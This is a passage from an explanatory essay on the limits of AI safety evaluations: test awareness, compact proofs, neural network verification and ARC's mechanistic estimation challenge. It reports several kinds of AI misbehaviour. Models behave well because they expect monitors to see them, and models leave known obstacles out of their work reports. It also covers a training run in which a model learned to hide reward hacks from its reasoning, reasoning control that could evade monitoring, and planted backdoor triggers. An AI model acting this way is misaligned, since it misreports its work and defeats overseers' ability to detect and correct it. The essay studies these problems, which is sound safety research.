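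All these problems would arise even if models behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. Recent models often show signs of recognizing tests, and Anthropic's investigators saw such signs in Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored about the same on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but a model can notice a test without changing what it does. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on Google's model, thezvi calls its test awareness "much higher" and finds mixed evidence on how much this matters.

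Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognizes 9,000 of them and behaves well in those because it recognizes them. Only the other 1,000 are evidence about its behavior when it believes the situation is real. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on its failure rate in such situations at 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day instead of 300. If the model recognizes every test, the tests set no upper limit on that rate. Testers don't know how many tests the model recognized, because it can recognize a test without mentioning it.

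Sometimes a model's reasoning reveals why it passed. OpenAI published an example in which a model was told not to use code for its calculations. The model considered whether anyone could tell if it used code, concluded that a monitor would see it, and decided that it had "better abide". Argon, considering whether to hijack a compiler, reasoned that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper" and must not do it. A benchmark would count both as good behavior, but neither reason would apply if the model expected nobody to find out.

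### The Google training run

Developers know of these cases because current models work through problems in writing before they answer, and people or other models can read that writing. Reading it is one of the best available checks on whether a good score is misleading. In October 2026 Google described how training can undermine this check.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the tests meant to check its code. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less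 frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model produces 100 hacks early in training, 89 openly discussed and 11 unmentioned. If the number of hacks then rises in line with the signs in the solutions, there are 126 at the end, 80 discussed and 46 unmentioned. The model is hacking more than before, and its unmentioned hacks have quadrupled. Yet a monitor that counts openly discussed hacks would show a fall of about a tenth, and one that counts hacking-related words would show a 61% improvement.

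Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is one small run with one comparison, and outsiders can't repeat it. It is still believable because Google had little to gain from publishing it, and because OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehavior in place and taught models to hide their intent.

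Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is sensible, but a reader can't tell from a score whether a developer followed it. A model that uses few hacking-related words could seldom hack, or it could have learned not to mention hacking.

### Private questions, fixed thresholds and outside testers

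Keeping some questions secret is the usual remedy for contamination. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set, and a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably overfitted to the public ones. But outsiders can't check the private questions for bad answers, as FutureHouse did with the public biology and chemistry questions. Questions are also hard to keep secret when testing a closed model, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a model from recognizing that a question is part of a test.

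Developers can also commit publicly, before testing, to the tests they will run, the models they will compare and the score that would count as a failure. This would prevent a good deal of selective reporting. According to thezvi, Google varied which earlier Gemini model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always did better. He found the clearest case in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

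In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, no expert team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but thezvi again complains that the company did not say what score would have changed its decision. Developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgment. One argument for this is that a fixed threshold on a poor test can force a bad decision. But outsiders can't check an overall judgment the way they can check whether a score crossed a published threshold.

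Thresholds don't help with properties that nobody has thought to test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, an ability that could help a model evade monitoring. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

Outside testers have less reason to choose flattering tests or hide bad results, though how much they can find depends on the access a developer gives them. They can also examine the benchmarks themselves. Mantell and Stewart report that, of eight benchmarks, Epoch had recently verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to assess the other four. Checking whether a particular model's score is right is a further step.

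However, an outside tester who sees no failures in 10,000 trials gets the same 0.03% upper limit on the failure rate as the developer would, and a model that recognizes its developer's tests may recognize the outsider's too. Measuring how often testers miss a bad model requires giving them one that is known to be bad, so researchers plant behaviors in models for others to find.

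## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof

A test score doesn't show what a model does on untested inputs, and a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method meant to avoid both problems. A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a model's performance over all possible inputs. It is shorter than a test of every input because it uses an explanation of how the model works. A skeptic can accept the bound without believing the explanation.

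### Bounds that survive a false explanation

The central tool is a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network in a form the program can use, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A bound of 0.95 means the network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, state the condition that makes a verifier useful to a skeptic. The verifier V takes the network's weights θ and an explanation π, and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy α(θ). The inequality V(θ, π) ≤ α(θ) must hold for every π, including false ones. Otherwise an author could submit an "explanation" that just asserts 100% accuracy, and the verifier would return that figure.

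As with Lean's kernel, using such a verifier doesn't require trusting the author. The verifier returns a number, which is low for a poor explanation, whereas the kernel only accepts or rejects.

Many verifiers start by building an idealized network that does exactly what the explanation describes, then work out how far the real network can depart from it. Suppose that on some input the ideal network gives the right answer a score of 10 and the best wrong answer 6. If the real network's score for the right answer is at most 1 lower, and its score for any wrong answer at most 2 higher, the right answer still wins, 9 to 8 at worst. If the explanation is false, the two networks will differ more. If each score could be off by 3, the right answer could lose 7 to 9, so the verifier can't count that input as correct, and the proven minimum accuracy is lower but still valid.

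A verifier can bound a network's accuracy without an explanation of the network. It can always return 0, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound for any network, or it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy, which takes too long for any realistic model. A good explanation gives a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less computation. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by how tight its bound is and how much computation the bound takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

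### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on a task small enough to check exhaustively. They trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind language models), from different random starting points, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer and one attention head. The task has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

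The explanation has two steps. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number, then copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the input contains 48 and 50, the 50 gets nearly 12 times as much. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this hardly matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

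The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies that differ in how much of it they use. The table gives the average bounds for four of them.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force (run every input) | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one correction | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |

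The cubic proof is named for the number of cases it examines, which grows with the cube of the number of allowed values. It relies on an attention head's output being a weighted average of what the head copies from each position. Roughly speaking, if the network outputs 50 for the input 10, 20, 50, 30 both when the 20 is replaced by a second 10 and when the 10 is replaced by a second 20, it must also output 50 for the original input. So the verifier only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (the position where the network produces its output) and one other. The verifier also assumes the worst possible order instead of trying them all.

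The shorter proof cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The network is as accurate as before, but the shorter proof can't cover some inputs that the network nearly always gets right.

Sub-cubic proofs are too short to examine every combination of three numbers. They treat parts of the network separately, take the worst case for each, and add the results. This can combine cases that never occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 points to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd and 9 when it is even, while another part adds 8 when it is odd and 3 when it is even. The true lead is 13 when the number is odd and 12 when it is even. Adding the separate worst cases gives only 8, because it combines the first part's 5 from the odd case with the second part's 3 from the even case.

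Gross and colleagues found a way to correct this. Before taking any worst case, they move the second part's average contribution for each kind of number into the first part, which gives the correct 12 in this example. In their experiments, the correction raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

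### Assuming the worst

The bounds fall because no explanation covers everything in a network. An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts to neutral values, such as averages, but a proof has to allow for the most damaging values because the explanation doesn't rule them out.

This worst-case assumption weakens the bound as errors accumulate. If a calculation contains 100 errors of 0.01 each, with random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 1. In a network, later steps also multiply the errors from earlier ones. Gross and colleagues replaced each of three matrices in the attention head with a simple approximation that had a small error. When these were combined, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound was useless.

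They could avoid the problem by multiplying out the matrices, but a compact proof is meant to save that work. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small in a trained network. If so, even a complete human explanation wouldn't give a short proof, and better interpretability research alone won't solve the problem. One response is to estimate typical behavior instead of assuming the worst case, but this gives up the guarantee.

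Some evidence suggests that the bounds measure understanding and not just the researchers' skill at algebra. One group of proofs assumes that attention depends only on the size of each number. Networks that fit this assumption more closely got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation. The researchers also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, the step whose inner workings they couldn't explain.

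Unlike the certificates Lean checks, each of these proofs combines a mathematical argument, written for human readers, that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type with a run of that program on a particular network. The paper prints the arguments but not the records of the runs, which a skeptic can repeat because the code is public. The trusted base then includes the written argument, the program meant to implement it, and the treatment of rounding errors. Someone could formalize all of this in a proof assistant, and a skeptic would need to do the reading only once, because the same argument covers every network with that design.

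The more serious limitation is the choice of property. Gross and colleagues point out that their method can handle any measure of performance that has a formal specification, but "has no hidden goal" still doesn't have one. A guarantee about average performance also doesn't rule out rare failures. A bound of 99.99% on this task would still allow the network to do something else on up to 1,677 inputs, and someone who had planted a secret trigger would need only one.

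### Two explanations of the same networks

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to examine a disagreement about small networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and must name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

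In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that such networks turn each permutation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and find the permutation that matches the product. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network and described a different algorithm. In their account, a neuron might detect that the combined permutation doesn't move object 1 to place 3, and raise the score of every answer that also doesn't. With enough such neurons, the right answer gets the highest score.

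Both papers had evidence. Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal interventions, in which researchers change part of a network and observe the effect on its output. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. So the interventions did not distinguish a network that fitted the explanation from one that didn't.

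Wu and colleagues then proposed a third account, after finding that each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the permutations only rearrange. In the main case, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. A network built exactly this way would treat all 14,400 inputs alike, because the score of each candidate answer would depend only on how it differs from the right one. The verifier can therefore check the idealized network with a single run. It then bounds the distance between the idealized and the real network, and counts the inputs on which the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than this bound.

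They trained 100 networks, all essentially perfect when tested on every input. The verifier based on their explanation proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. The saving should be larger for bigger sets of permutations, because the verifier's running time grows with the square of the number of permutations and brute force's grows with the cube. The verifier based on the explanation by Stander and colleagues gave a bound of 0% for every network.

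For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also gave a bound of 0%. The researchers inspected these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the description. Some, for example, lacked part of the expected set of neurons. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%. A faithfulness score averaged over all 100 networks might have hidden this split. The researchers say they learned from the failed proofs that they understood only about half of their models.

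The comparison with the earlier accounts is less decisive than "95% against 0%" makes it sound. Of those accounts, only the one by Stander and colleagues got its own verifier. The account by Chughtai and colleagues treats the crucial multiplication step as a black box, so there was little to turn into a proof. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the verifier for the Stander account, also had a rival explanation to defend. They acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a strict bound is itself an informal step, that they may have made needlessly harsh assumptions, and that a useless bound is not strong evidence against an explanation.

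A high bound is much harder to dispute. A supporter of the earlier account who thinks Wu and colleagues treated it unfairly can write a better verifier, which is a clearer way to respond than most disputes in interpretability offer. If that verifier is valid and returns a bound of 95% in less time than brute force, Wu and colleagues have to accept the result.

The dispute was partly between two incomplete descriptions of the same neurons. According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly, and a neuron fits the new account exactly when it has both of the properties they reported. The papers had missed how the neurons work together. The new account also explained why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another of the same size, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The common kind needs at least 25 neurons,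 and the rare kind needs at least 100.

The theorem is only about the network's accuracy, which anyone could have measured in 2.2 seconds. It supports the explanation indirectly, because it is hard to see how a badly wrong description could lead to a tight bound with so little computation. This doesn't show that the description is the only good one. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations for a single tiny network, and two of them could give equally good proofs.

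### From toy networks to language models

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand, for one type of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically. The method starts from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the internal numbers at many layers of a model with a single list of features. If the features at one layer predict those at the next, an algorithm can chain the predictions into a proof about the whole model.

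The worst-case problem recurs in the chain. The error at each layer is at most the previous error times some constant, plus any error that layer adds. If the constant is 3 and every layer adds 0.1, the upper limits on the error after each of the first four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0. The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got informative bounds within single layers but none for the whole model, and they don't expect the current procedure to give any. They consider the error term itself, which measures how strongly features interact, the most useful result. A crosscoder trained to keep this term small retained about 60% of a layer's performance with only one feature per neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

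Neural-network verifiers in the older sense are programs from a separate field that take a network, a set of inputs and a property, and try to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A typical question is whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. There are far too many such images to test individually, so the program calculates a range for each number inside the network that contains the number's value for every image in the set.

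*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how the bounds calculated for a network can be too loose. The network takes two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and adds their sum to their difference. The second input cancels out, leaving twice the first, so the output lies between −2 and 2. A program that tracks only ranges calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, and so bounds the output between −4 and 4. Better methods track how each number depends on the original inputs, but this takes a lot of memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin fell back on simple ranges for part of the calculation, the bounds for one six-layer network became looser by more than 700.

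If the ranges are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the inputs into smaller sets and try again on each. The general problem is NP-complete even for common simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and the verifier can run out of time before it gets an answer.

Researchers measure progress in neural network verification through an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest one, which eleven teams entered, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tests include image classifiers and controllers, and each set of questions has a total time limit of six hours. Teams earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

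The organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to supply an input that breaks the property, and the organizers run the network on it. A tool reporting that the property holds doesn't have to supply a proof that others can check, so a false "holds" can go unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. Model checkers had the same asymmetry before researchers made them produce certificates.

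Even the result of running a counterexample can be disputed, because verifiers often reason about exact real numbers while computers round. Earlier competitions allowed for this with a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organizers fixed the exact software for the check and stopped counting near misses against tools that had reported a proof. They acknowledge that the verdict on an input very close to the boundary can still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic. Fetzer's point about the gap between programs and physical machines therefore applies to networks too.

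### Circuits and features with guarantees

Interpretability researchers have begun to use these verifiers on their own claims. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in four small vision networks that classify handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs or help an aircraft taxi. They placed the full network and the candidate circuit side by side, fed both the same input, and used a verifier to prove that their outputs differ by at most a set amount anywhere in a small region around each test image.

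For comparison, they also found circuits in the usual way, by checking agreement on sample images. Depending on the network, only 9.5% to 46.5% of those circuits stayed within the limit throughout the region. All the verified circuits stayed within it by construction, and they were only slightly larger. In the object classifier, for instance, they averaged 19 components instead of 16. But a search that took a quarter of a second the usual way took about 50 minutes with verification.

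The same technique addresses part of Miller and colleagues' complaint about faithfulness scores. Hadad and colleagues had the verifier cover a range of replacement values for the rest of the network, instead of using only zero or an average. Circuits found with either of those standard choices passed this stricter test between 33% and 63% of the time.

Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time is a poor test for superfluous components in a circuit. In a simplified version of their example, a circuit calculates b XOR a XOR a. Removing any one of the three parts changes the output, so all three seem necessary. But a XOR a is always 0, so removing both copies of a leaves the output unchanged. They identify conditions under which a simple search avoids this problem.

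These are real guarantees, but they hold only in small regions around chosen images, and for networks far smaller than a language model. They show which components matter, but not what those components do.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to GPT-2. They studied sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. In one of their examples, the stand-in's most active features for a sentence concern growing a pathogen. After a small rewording that keeps the meaning, the top features concern workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

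GPT-2 itself may be part of the problem, because it changes its prediction of the next word for 21% of such single-synonym changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore asked a narrower question, which was how far the stand-in can depart from the layer it imitates over a region that covers many rewordings of a sentence. At layer 1 they could typically certify that every internal number would be off by less than 1. An error of 1 isn't negligible, since rewording a sentence changes the model's own numbers by about that much. The gap was larger in later layers. Direct attacks found larger errors there too, so loose bounds weren't the cause.

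Retraining the stand-in for one layer with the verifier's bound as part of the training goal cut the certified gap by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Chaining them would require a proof that every output of one layer falls within the region certified for the next, and for the retrained layer that region was still about five times too small. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so a certified account of a frontier model's features is a long way off.

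*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves narrower statements about attention that hold for every change to the input within a bounded set, such as that the words a head attends to most stay the same.

Another approach is to change the network until a proof becomes feasible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to find and verify a circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark in a trained model the size of GPT-2. When this failed, Somani removed the network's normalization steps, replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs, and retrained only the weights applied to those programs' outputs.

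The resulting circuit has three connections, and a solver confirmed in about a minute that it chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the prompts would have been enough to confirm this, but the solver also proved that small disturbances to the network's final internal numbers can't change the choice. Closing brackets requires the same kind of algorithm, but the circuit extracted for that task was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

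Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". The paper states that the verified object is not the original model and that the claims cover only the 1,280 prompts. A developer could in principle build models with verification in mind, as Ladner and Althoff also recommend, and removing the normalization reduced performance very little. But a proof about a modified copy does not help someone decide whether to trust the model a company already sells.

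### A certificate for a copy

A proof can also succeed because it claims very little. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) extracts "mechanisms" from language models and issues a certificate for each. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and BlockCert produces a substitute for each one. The certificate records how closely the substitute matched the original block on a set of prompts, and includes cryptographic hashes that act as fingerprints of the data. A small program rechecks the hashes, recalculates the measurements and confirms that they meet the stated thresholds.

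This is excellent by several standards that interpretability research usually fails to meet. The claim is exact, an outsider with the files can rerun the check, and two checkers should agree. The results also look impressive. Andric replaced every block of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the rebuilt model's prediction score on the test prompts was within 0.00006 of the original's score of about 253.

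The substitutes match the original blocks so closely because they have the same design and BlockCert copies the weights directly. Andric says this too, and attributes the remaining errors entirely to numerical differences between two programs that do the same calculation. The certificate therefore shows that copying a network gives nearly the same network. By the standard of compact proofs, the "explanation" is as long as the network it explains and saves no work. Andric acknowledges that people would still have to interpret the extracted weights.

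BlockCert also includes a theorem checked in Lean. If each substitute block is within a certain error of the original for every input, and no block can magnify a difference by more than a certain factor, then the rebuilt model stays within a calculable distance of the original. The proof is sound, but Andric measured the errors on only ten prompts, with 251 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, which doesn't establish that the error limits hold for every input, as the theorem requires.

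The magnification factors are also very large, between about 160,000 and 600,000 for the five blocks that Andric reports. If all 22 blocks had factors of at least 100,000, the theorem would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to about 10¹⁰² by the last. The largest error Andric observed was about 2. So a skeptic can verify this theorem by running Lean, but the result places no practical limit on what the rebuilt model might do.

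The format may be worth keeping. Andric also used it to document a deliberate change to TinyLlama that made the model refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none, and others can check what was changed and measured. If someone replaced a block with a much simpler substitute that people could understand, the same file would record how much accuracy was lost, at least on the prompts tested. With copied weights, the certificate is more like the factorization 1 × 8051, which anyone can check but which doesn't help them find out whether 8051 is prime.

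## Scoring explanations by the predictions they make

Worst-case bounds are too loose for all but tiny networks, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory research group, does not require guarantees. It judges an explanation by whether an algorithm can use it to predict a network's average behavior, such as its accuracy. The prediction should be at least as good as an average over random test runs that use the same amount of computation.

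People don't have to be able to read the explanation. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), it is formal text that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human.

### Predicting from the weights

A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's average behavior computed from its weights instead of from sample runs. For example, a single unit might double its first input, subtract its second, and output the difference if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the inputs are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Doubling a number quadruples its variance, and the variances of independent numbers add even when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. The unit's average output is then √(5/(2π)), or about 0.892.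 Estimating this average from 10,000 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.013, and each further decimal place would take 100 times as many runs.

With many layers the calculation is no longer exact, because the outputs of one layer are correlated and don't follow a bell curve. The estimator has to make assumptions, for example that two quantities with no known connection are independent. If an assumption is false, the estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a false explanation in a compact proof can only lower the bound.

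A skeptic can still check the estimate, without reading the explanation or accepting its assumptions, by running the network on a very large random sample and measuring how far off the estimate was. One close estimate could be luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, or over many copies of one network with noise added to the weights. The resulting track record supports trust in the method only for similar networks and inputs.

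The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always compete with random sampling. Roughly, for any computational budget, some mechanistic procedure has a mean squared error no larger than that of sampling, provided it is given suitable advice about the network, which serves as the explanation.

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking for himself, offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method never relies on unseen behavior resembling observed behavior. His example is estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 600 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60%. Someone using a mechanistic method might start from a reason to expect half,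 correct only for the 1,000 numbers checked, and estimate 50.00001%. The rule is meant to guard against models that behave well only when they recognize a test.

### Counting surprise

An accurate estimate may still leave much of a network unexplained. ARC's stricter standard, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. An event with a 1 in 2 chance carries one bit, and an event with a 1 in 4 chance carries two. If a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, that is 20 bits of surprise to someone who expected it to guess.

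An explanation should reduce total surprise, counting both the surprise in every fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and the surprise that remains given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

*AlgZoo* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) analyzes a network with ten parameters that takes two numbers and outputs which one is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times. The possible inputs form a plane, which the network divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, it compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In four wedges, the answer is right as long as a particular multiplier is the larger one. In the other two, the multipliers have to be almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about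 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, without running the network. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in absolute value, takes 14 bits. Checking which multiplier is larger in four wedges takes 4 more, and the two near-equalities take 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization that training did. That comparison is easier to dispute than the error rate, because ARC judged the amount of optimization instead of measuring it. In practice, ARC relies mostly on squared error.

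### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling; more or less full understanding |
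| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding; no adequate estimate |

ARC learned a good deal about the 432-parameter network. For instance, one of its 16 neurons approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. But most of the neurons in the trained network are too densely connected to describe this way, and ARC couldn't turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Many interpretability papers would present such findings as an explanation, but ARC calls its explanation incomplete and says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

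Two readers attempted the challenge in comments on the post. One found a formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, that closely fits four of the neurons. The other described the network's internal state as moving along a spiral, and later reduced the network to a simple linear calculation for each pattern of active neurons. Neither reported an estimate that matched sampling. Much of their evidence also came from watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to derive such patterns from the weights.

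### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC has had more success with random, untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, May 2026) presents a method that beats sampling on wide random networks without running them. The method passes a statistical summary of the network's signals from each layer to the next. The summary includes the signals' averages and correlations and, in versions that need more compute, how far the signals depart from a bell curve.

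The next month, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on it. Entrants are given the weights of a random network and must estimate its average outputs over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). They can use any method, including sampling.

In the first main phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), entrants had enough computation to run each network on roughly 65,000 inputs. The organizers used about 15,000 times as many, roughly a billion, for the reference answers. Software measures computation by counting arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computation limit it used, and lower is better. The multiplier has a minimum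 so that an inaccurate guess can't win just by using very little computation. The final ranking comes from rerunning the entries on new networks that no entrant has seen.

Sampling did better in that phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, Team Puffi reported a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for a mechanistic entry. The team's best entry, which it describes in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better. It ran the network mainly on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones, and added a smaller correction calculated from the weights.

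Some entrants may also have tried to cheat. A participant in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* noticed an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, as if someone had tailored it to the public set. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the organizers removed two entries from the top of the public ranking whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

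For the second phase, the organizers chose wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to make methods like ARC's more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The change worked. In September, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described a mechanistic entry, ranked about tenth, that scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. These were interim standings, five weeks before submissions closed on October 17. The two phases suggest that mechanistic estimates can easily beat sampling on some random networks, but that the best published ones still lose on deeper, narrower networks. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough method exists.

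Claude wrote all the code for 504aldo's entry, and 504aldo published it with a list of 25 ideas that had failed. Another entrant tested one regularity that 504aldo had reported and couldn't find it. The two had measured different quantities, partly because 504aldo had mixed up two versions of the claim in the post. 504aldo then corrected the documentation. The disagreement was easy to settle because both sides could state the claim as a formula and run it.

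### What the score cannot tell

Anyone can measure an entry's error, but deciding whether its method is mechanistic takes judgment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore awards a separate prize at its own discretion. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimized by a language model.

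ARC had hoped to replace this judgment with a formal test. The squared error of random sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough for its squared errors to have a finite sum. People or AI systems could then have searched for mechanistic estimators by looking for this property alone.

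In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 4, 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample rules out the strongest versions of the hope but not the matching sampling principle. They also note that sampling with carefully spaced inputs often has a finite total squared error without being mechanistic, so the test would have accepted methods it was meant to exclude.

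### Predicting which answers are robust

Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* asks for predictions about much larger, trained models. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a competition in which AI systems solve difficult new mathematics problems. Entrants in the interpretability challenge build a system that examines a language model and a problem and decides whether the model answers robustly or relies on a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant feature of the wording. The organizers rank entries by how often they are right on a held-out test set, with a separate ranking for models below 10 billion parameters. Submissions closed on October 25, and the workshop is on December 11.

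An entrant's account of how the model reasons earns no points unless it leads to correct predictions. But the score depends on how the organizers label each model. They label it spurious if changing the problem shows that it relies on a spurious pattern, and robust if it passes all their checks. A model that relies on a pattern they didn't test would count as robust, so an entry that found the pattern would lose points. The validation set also covers every type of model in the test set, so an entry might do well by recognizing the model instead of analyzing its reasoning.

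### Random networks and dangerous ones

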